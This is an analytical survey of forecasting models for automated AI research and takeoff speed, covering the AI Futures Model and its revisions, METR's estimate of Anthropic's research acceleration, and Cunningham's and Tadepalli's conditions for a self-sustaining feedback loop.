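Davidson's 2023 model and GATE both estimate the compute needed for full automation from comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, instead uses a trend in AI capabilities. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates performance on coding tasks until companies no longer need human programmers, then calculates how fast software improves after that. Since then the group has revised its forecasts to be years sooner, after an earlier revision had made them years later.

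According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in about 2040, but with recent figures for compute and algorithms it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Coding first, then judgement

The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace a project's whole coding staff. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. From then on, AI does all the software research. The final milestone is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks.

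In the model, research effort depends on how many experiments a project can run and how much it learns from each. Coding labour and compute determine the number of experiments, and research taste determines how much the project learns from each one. As in Davidson's model, research effort raises software efficiency and therefore effective compute. In this model, effective compute then determines AI's coding ability and research taste in the next step.

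Separating coding from taste matters because of the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Faster coding helps less and less once a shortage of chips limits experiments, but better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland's median estimate in August 2026 was that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is four times as valuable as one chosen by a median researcher. AI could have better taste than top researchers, so the model can produce a software explosion even if labour is a poor substitute for compute.

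### Fitting the model to the present

The original model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs using time horizons from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes with a given reliability. The modellers simulate recent years as if humans had done all the research, which gives an effective compute for each past date. They use these values to plot time horizons against effective compute instead of date, then extend the trend to the horizon they think an automated coder needs.

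They then fit a second curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do. The curve reaches 100% at the automated coder milestone, and they adjust it to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding now.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the values come from data.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Growth of the leading project's compute and staff | past growth, with a projected slowdown |
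| Trend in coding ability | METR's time horizons |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | past software progress |
| How quickly AI's taste improves | how fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Present coding speed-up | staff surveys, experiments and judgement |
| Horizon an automated coder needs | judgement |
| Whether later horizon doublings get easier | mostly a theoretical argument |

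The judgements at the bottom of the table can matter more than the measurements above them. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough for an automated coder, or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Lifland estimates that it would have to be about 130 years.

### A curve that had to accelerate

The dispute over the shape of this curve began with an earlier forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. That was the forecasters' most likely year, though their median dates were later. The blogger titotal objected that acceleration was built into the supporting model's curves.

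To illustrate the problem, suppose AI has a horizon of one hour and the next doubling takes four months. The table gives the time to reach two possible requirements, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Pace of later doublings | One-month horizon | 130-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes four months | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |

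With the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years, even if it starts at one minute instead of one hour. The forecast then depends heavily on the assumed 10%, and measurements of current ability hardly affect it.

The AI Futures Project expects acceleration because, if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. This is a good argument that growth in the horizon must depart from an exponential at some point, but it doesn't show that it has already done so. The group accepts that a sudden jump later would also fit the argument.

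In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project defended the model overall but acknowledged some mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. The main correction would have delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder.

The December 2025 model made a much larger change. With Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to four causes:

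- about two years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research before full coding automation
- about one year to slower projected growth in compute and staff
- about one year to including compute for experiments, which the old model left out
- about one year to other parameters, mostly those governing the time horizon trend

The first item corrects a serious omission. The old model in effect set β to zero, so if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever. The old model also had a bug that overstated how much early AI would help. Lifland and his colleagues say these modelling changes shifted their views more than new evidence did.

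They still kept the accelerating horizon curve as the default, but users can switch it off. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, a purely exponential curve delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If horizons double about every four months, as in the most recent data, even the exponential curve gives 2030.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for this sensitivity. The model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one for how much harder or easier each horizon doubling gets can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI R&D is late 2032, which suggests that an early-2030s forecast doesn't depend on the accelerating curve.

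Another objection is that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch AI's capability index with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 33 times would equal about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. A required horizon of 130 years already leaves some room for the messiness of real work, but Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which a fixed allowance can't correct.

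### Using the speed-up itself

In August 2026 the modellers reduced their reliance on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The modellers prefer uplift because they have a clearer idea of how much an automated coder would provide.

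Their simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the required uplift is 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20 in spring 2028.

This method relies on a measurement of present uplift instead of an argument about an infinite horizon. If present uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR experiment that METR thought was biased downward, the same calculation gives 33 months. Staff surveys at Anthropic gave an uplift of 4. An error of this size shifts the date by a year or so, while the disputed horizon parameter can shift it by two decades.

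The same update corrected the simulation of recent history, which was based on the assumption that humans did all the research. That assumption had become inaccurate because AI was already contributing, and it would have made the forecasts too early.

### Whether taste can sustain an explosion

After the automated coder, the most important question is whether better taste improves taste further, fast enough that each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project calls this case a taste-only singularity. The comparison holds compute fixed and ignores further gains in coding. As in Eth and Davidson's toy example, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

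The AI 2027 model used r values of 1.56 and 2.77 at different points, so each doubling took between 64% and 78% as long as the one before. The acceleration was again built into the model's assumptions. The modellers had inferred r crudely from their own guess about how long humans alone would take to reach the next milestone.

The new median replaces 1/r with 0.315/0.248. In the law of motion, this is equivalent to research effort rising as A^0.248 through better taste while β is 0.315:

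g_A is proportional to A^(0.248 − 0.315) = A^(−0.067).

The exponent is negative, so progress slows, with each doubling taking about 20% longer than the last. The equivalent of r is 0.79, close to the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues measured for chess. The two numbers come from very different evidence, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. The uncertainty is wide, and the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of the simulations, they speed up at least as much as in the AI 2027 model.

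A loop below the threshold can still shorten takeoff a great deal. With the median exponents, constant staff and chips, and software efficiency initially growing at 1.1 log points a year, gaining four orders of magnitude in efficiency would take about 12 years with improving taste and about 50 years without it. The full model is faster than either case because it also includes growing compute and coding automation.

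With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a 26% chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. In August the modellers added the time needed to train each new AI model, the delay Ord and Davidson had studied, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

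In a basic sensitivity analysis, the modellers found that a few parameters matter much more than the rest, and their website has sliders for the five most influential. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's biggest disagreement about takeoff after full automation is how fast taste improves. In August, Kokotajlo's value for this slope was 3, Halstead's was 2.69 and Lifland's was 2.3. Under the original method, the shape of the horizon curve matters most for when the automated coder arrives.

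### Forecasts that moved back and then forward

The rows in the table cover different milestones, so they do not form a single trend. Each forecast is the authors' own unless the row lists a model.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028 in the AI 2027 model, depending on the curve |
| December 2025 | superhuman coder | December 2031 in the new model |
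| December 2025 | automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, Lifland's earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | automated coder | Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | all the authors think 2027 likely |

The ranges around these medians are very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's 10th percentile for full coding automation was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier. The AI 2027 scenario was also closer to events than the long December timelines suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

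The November revision followed a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. The authors therefore discarded every simulation that didn't match the estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

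The update allows a rough estimate of the date without the feedback. A linear extrapolation of the recent improvement in taste, with no further acceleration from automation, gives July 2027 with median parameters. This still includes the help AI already provides. If removing that help slowed the pace by a factor of 1.7, the eight months from November to July would become almost 14, moving the date to about the start of 2028. AI's contribution therefore brings the milestone forward by around 11 months, though part of this gap exists because the filtered simulations start with better taste.

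Filtering is reasonable if the model's structure is right and its parameter values were too conservative. But an observation in the top 4% of a forecast is also a reason to doubt the structure or the observation itself. Lifland and his colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, the median date moved later.

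The acceleration may also have a different cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) notes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Both may have had the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks growth in compute for experiments is a likely driver. He adds that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. The step from AI research to expertise in everything else is an assumption of the model, and that step may require data that are slow to collect. This objection seems stronger against the 35% to 65% forecast than against the one about AI researchers.

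### Six weeks of delay, three days of effect

With training runs added, the model can estimate the effect of postponing one. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large dataset) by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

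The effect is small because researchers keep finding better algorithms during the delay with the help of existing models, and the run that starts in January can use those six extra weeks of discoveries. The company mainly loses the extra help the new model would have given during those weeks. For example, if that model would have made research 6% faster, a 42-day delay would set the company back about two and a half days.

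Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. This rule applies to every new model, unlike a single postponed run, so it also covers models late in takeoff that speed up research much more. Lifland estimates that if a company followed the 14-day rule throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait.

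Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim is about Anthropic's competitive position, and it can be true even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The two-to-three-day estimate depends on how much of AI's progress requires new pretraining. Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed such advances as a weakness of his own proposal to limit pretraining. But his data, discussed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), show that pretraining results had improved unusually fast over the past year or so. If the next large gain in research ability requires a newly pretrained model, a six-week delay would set progress back by more than a few days.

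## Measuring the loop as it stands: Cunningham and colleagues, 2026

Most of the models so far describe what happens once AI does nearly all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback loop already is. They express its strength as the product of three numbers that AI companies could measure, and fill in rough values from public data. In September 2026, they estimated that the loop had a little over half the strength it needed to keep progress accelerating by itself.

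### The condition

Better software produces a more capable model, and the more capable model adds to research effort. If C stands for capability, the loop accelerates when

r × (effort response) × (capability response) > 1.

The returns to research, r, have the same meaning as before. The effort response is the percentage by which research effort rises when C rises by 1%. The capability response is the percentage by which C rises when software efficiency rises by 1%.

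This is the earlier rule that growth accelerates when r·s exceeds 1, where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. Here s equals the effort response multiplied by the capability response. Human staff and chips again stay fixed.

Capability has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They define C so that one index point equals one log point of C. A different scale would change both responses but not their product.

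Cunningham and colleagues measure the capability response by comparing index scores with training compute across models. Each log point of compute is associated with about 6.5 more index points, or about 4.5 per doubling. They assume that software efficiency has the same effect as compute. If some algorithms work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the 6.5 estimate may be wrong for software even if it is right for compute.

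### Using budgets to measure research effort

Calculating r also requires the growth rate of research effort, which combines human researchers (L), compute for experiments (E) and inference compute for running AI researchers (K). The growth rates of these three inputs have to be weighted, and if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of its budget can serve as the weight.

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on research, $300 million of it on staff. Expanding everything by 1% costs $10 million and produces 1% more research effort. Expanding only the staff by 1% costs $3 million. A lab that minimises costs shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research, so those $3 million produce 0.3% more effort. The elasticity of effort with respect to staff therefore equals staff's share of costs. Writing S for each share gives

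g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K.

Ho and Whitfill weighted OpenAI's staff and compute in this way. If a company misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect that misjudgment. They can also mislead during a chip shortage, because an extra chip is worth more than its price to a lab that can't buy all the chips it wants.

One could instead subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending, but no ready-made price index fits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly while wages don't.

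Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental compute each roughly triple every year, so the weights for these two inputs don't matter. They leave out the growth of inference compute, for which they have no spending data. They also take software efficiency to triple each year, based on Ho and colleagues' study of language models. This gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

The neat result comes from using the same rounded figure for both growth rates, so it is weak evidence that returns are close to 1.

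Leaving out inference compute was safer for 2024 than for 2026. The share of OpenAI's research compute that ran internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months, or 9.2 log points a year, so it must have started below 1%. Even if coding models averaged only 5% of research spending over that period, and staff and experiments made up the rest, they would have raised the growth of effort from 1.10 to 1.50. If software had still only tripled each year, r would have been 0.73. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their figure for software growth also dates from before coding agents spread, so it covers roughly the same period as their figure for effort.

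### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

With r at 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the effort response has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so one more index point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

Nobody has measured that directly, so Cunningham and colleagues use an average. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 index points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up, according to the company's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain is 1.39 log points, and dividing by 16 gives 0.087,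 or about 9% per index point.

The calculation combines a speed-up from Mythos Preview with a score from a different model. It also treats a speed-up of labour as a speed-up of all research. If labour counts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, a fourfold speed-up of labour raises effort by a factor of 1.6, or 2.9% per point.

The table repeats the calculation with lower speed-ups from a METR (2026) survey, in which 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast.

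| Speed-up | Effort gained per index point | If labour is a third of research | r needed for acceleration, without the labour adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (value, low) | 2.1% | 0.7% | 7.3 |
| 2 (value, high) | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.6 |
| 3 (speed) | 6.9% | 2.3% | 2.2 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff) | 8.7% | 2.9% | 1.8 |

The table assumes no speed-up in early 2025. METR's respondents put the value gain at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. If the index rose by 14 points in between, the value gain grew by about 3% per point.

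A higher r could reverse the conclusion about the fourfold speed-up. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models is 1.9, just above the required 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software improves tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 and lower the required gain per point to about 7%.

But r and the capability response are not independent. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute fivefold, effective compute grew by 3.9 log points a year. At 6.5 index points per log point, the index would have risen by 25 points a year, but it rose by about 14. Matching that rise would take a capability response of about 3.6, which would raise the required gain from 7% to 13%. If software efficiency instead tripled each year, the same check gives a required gain of 19%. The threshold is therefore less sensitive to the disputed pace of software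 progress than it first appears, though slower growth in research effort would still lower it.

Cost shares give another way to estimate the effort response. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate from two older studies that an index point improves AI researchers about as much as running 15% to 30% more of them. Multiplying this percentage by inference compute's share of research spending gives the effort response. To reach 0.15, a lab would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers if the percentage is 30%, and all of it if the percentage is 15%. No lab publishes this share. The estimate also implies that doubling software efficiency improves AI researchers as much as one to two doublings of their number, a range that includes the factor of 2 that Davidson and Houlden used.

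### A weak loop can still double the pace

Falling short of the threshold doesn't mean that AI has little effect. Suppose staff and chips keep growing, and let g_X be their contribution to the growth of research effort. On a balanced growth path, ignoring the capability that comes from larger training runs,

g_A = r · (g_X + s · g_A), and therefore g_A = r · g_X / (1 − r·s).

With the fourfold speed-up, r·s is 0.56 and software eventually improves 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. With a twofold speed-up, r·s is 0.28 and software eventually improves 1.4 times as fast. In both cases, progress would gradually slow if the company stopped adding staff and chips. An AI company could therefore see its rate of progress double while the loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

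### How far to trust the speed-ups

The fourfold figure is the most important input and among the least reliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post's author thinks this is very unlikely.

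METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR asked its own respondents about value as well as speed because AI changes which tasks people choose. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in minutes instead of days. The speed gain is huge, but the researcher might never have built the dashboard without AI, and it may not be worth days of work.

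Code volume can be measured without asking for opinions, but inferring research output from it requires strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding is half of research and σ is 1, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, researchers would not have found it worthwhile to write eight times as much code.

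Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's conclusion. A reader of Kwa's post gave a reason to doubt the conclusion. The reader's colleagues could test more product ideas once code became easier to produce, but they found good ones about as often as before. People write more code that they throw away when code is easy to produce.

Controlled trials should settle such questions, but they are getting harder to run. An influential METR trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. In a later trial, AI sped up returning participants by an estimated factor of only about 1.2. METR (2026) thinks this figure is probably a bad measure of the real effect. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. The trial probably missed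 the people and tasks that gain most from AI, so its result is best read as a lower bound.

### One company at twice its old pace

The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR evaluators spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

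Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

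Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In interviews described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal emoji polls, staff reported on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast.

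AI could be speeding people up 12-fold while speeding up progress only twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from the twofold figure. Training compute accounts for part of AI progress and hasn't sped up, so software progress must be about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, labour must be four to nine times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate of the labour speed-up to roughly tenfold.

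Even this large speed-up falls short of the condition. If labour accounts for half of research, a tenfold gain multiplies effort by 3.2, or 1.15 log points. If Anthropic's models gained 27 index points in the year to October 2026, about 1.9 times the usual 14, each point brought at most 4.3% more effort. That upper limit assumes the whole speed-up happened within that year.

Cotra nevertheless warns that the acceleration could compound quickly, and concludes that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Whether the loop could sustain itself with fixed staff and chips is a separate test, and a company can pass either one alone. The acceleration did surprise forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,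 notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

Chan and colleagues say that reporting by AI companies is incomplete and uneven. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and OpenAI reports using it in practically every part of the company. Widespread use is a poor guide to the strength of the loop because it doesn't show how much faster the models improve as a result.

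### Why the average may be out of date

The 9% is an average over 16 index points, while the condition depends on what the next point adds. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain per point rose in a straight line from zero, the latest point would be worth twice the average. That is 17% for a fourfold speed-up and 8.7% for a twofold one, and only the 17% is above the threshold.

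Davidson's minimum gain from automation, 1/(1−x), is a reason to expect such a rise. Chan and colleagues note Anthropic's report that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision went from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Suppose each index point adds another 2.5 percentage points to that share. At 26%, the next point raises research output by at least 3.4%, because AI takes over about a thirtieth of the 74% of work that people still do. At 84%, the same 2.5 points are almost a sixth of the remaining work, and the gain exceeds 15%. This calculation leaves out experiments, which would reduce the gain if compute is scarce.

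Anthropic's self-reports don't yet show a rise in the gain per index point. The reported speed-up went from 4 to 12 between April and October 2026. If the company's models improved by about 13 index points in that time, the gain was 8% per point, much the same as the earlier average. But one figure comes from a formal survey and the other from an emoji poll. These are hardly comparable, so a moderate rise could easily be hidden. Chan and colleagues also judge that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

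### Narrow and broad capabilities

The calculation treats capability as one number, but the loop only requires AI to be good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The condition for accelerating software progress depends only on narrow capabilities.

For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, each software gain has to keep improving them almost as much as before. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes software progress 7% faster but reduces what a given software gain adds to broad capabilities by 10%. Broad progress then slows by about 4% with each doubling (1.07 × 0.90 ≈ 0.96), even as software progress accelerates. This could happen if broad skills need data from the physical world, or from jobs where it takes months to find out whether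 a decision was good.

AI's record in research looks uneven. On optimisation problems with a clear score, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they fail most complex debugging tasks. One METR experiment used NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in training speed. AI agents find their first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they find almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that running more AI researchers currently adds little to the loop once the easy improvements have been made. Some gains are also limited by the hardware. For example, code that already runs at 50% of the chips' possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

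The evidence on whether AI can come up with new research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which AI-generated ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in taste and execution.

AI's research taste may be improving, though. Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow progress could quickly become broad if a narrow system discovered something that helps everywhere, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

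AI's effects on the wider economy were still hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A benchmark index could rise at twice its previous pace for some time before figures like these changed. If the gains are mostly narrow, the delay would come from what AI still can't do as well as from slow adoption.

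## Separating efficiency from capability: Tadepalli's 2026 calibration

Most of these models measure research effort as a single quantity, so one strong AI researcher always equals some number of weak ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

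Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. By his best estimates, capability easily exceeds its threshold and efficiency barely exceeds its own.

Tadepalli's model only partly removes the problem. It counts better work on a task as higher efficiency, so enough mediocre attempts at a task still equal one brilliant attempt. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The assumption seems reasonable for fixing bugs, but much less so for choosing a research direction.

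### Why neither part is enough alone

In the model, people can do every research task and AI can do a share x of them. L is the number of human researchers, and M is the amount of work AI can do, measured in human researchers. Staff and chips stay fixed, so M grows only when efficiency improves. The company assigns people and AI to tasks so as to get the most research, which gives

R = [x^(1/σ) · M^ρ + (1−x)^(1/σ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

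Tadepalli takes σ = 0.61 from GATE. The formula applies until x exceeds M/(L+M). Beyond that point, the company has too little AI labour for all the tasks AI can do, so people do some of them and R equals L + M.

Research effort therefore can't exceed either L + M or L/(1−x)^2.6. The second limit is Davidson's 1/(1−x)^3 recalculated for a slightly lower σ. The table shows research effort as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone.

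| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 367 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour less than triples research effort, because the tasks that only people can do limit the total. If AI labour stays at ten times the human staff, learning to do 99% of tasks instead of 90% adds nothing, because the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. A fixed amount of AI labour, like a fixed population in Jones's model, can't keep technology growing exponentially.

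### The efficiency ratio: 1.07

Suppose a 1% rise in the level of AI technology, A, raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The human ceiling on research then rises by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, research effort grows only as fast as the slower of AI labour and the human ceiling. By the law of motion, progress accelerates indefinitely only if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

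A has no natural unit, so η, μ and β can't be measured separately. But on a balanced growth path, λ/β equals g_A/g_R, and substituting this turns both conditions into ratios of growth rates that can be observed:

efficiency ratio = g_e / g_R, and capability ratio = g_u / ((1−σ) · g_R).

Here g_e is the growth rate of efficiency, and g_u is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. The efficiency ratio is r, measured for running AI instead of training it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86, so the ratio is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

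The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the prices of open-weight models. By this estimate, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year (1.17 log points). The other three estimates are based on training and each get a sixth of the weight: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 for language-model innovations that help equally at every scale.

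Small changes to these choices can move the ratio across the threshold. Without the 0.09 estimate, which is far below the others, the ratio would be 1.26. If research effort included compute for experiments, effort would grow by 1.15 log points a year and the ratio would be 0.80. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the price data cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli also assumes that AI contributed little to research effort in those years. If it contributed noticeably, effort grew faster than staff and both ratios are too high.

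Even if 1.07 is exactly right, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the pace of progress by only about 5%.

### From time horizons to the capability ratio

The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, because no public list of those tasks exists. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only aggregate shares. He uses METR's time horizons instead, with three assumptions:

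- AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon h, and no longer ones.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes a person.
- Above four hours, task lengths follow a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail that economists often use for incomes.

The share of research hours in tasks longer than h is then proportional to h^(−k), where a smaller k means that more of the work is in very long tasks. It follows that

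g_u = k · g_h.

Tadepalli estimates that k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the remaining human-only work, since 2^(−1.31) is 0.40. For the growth of the horizon he uses METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if compute were fixed. He attributes about 46% of it to software. The capability ratio is then

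(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45.

Each doubling of cumulative research thus shrinks the human-only share of tasks 2.5-fold and raises the ceiling it puts on research 11-fold.

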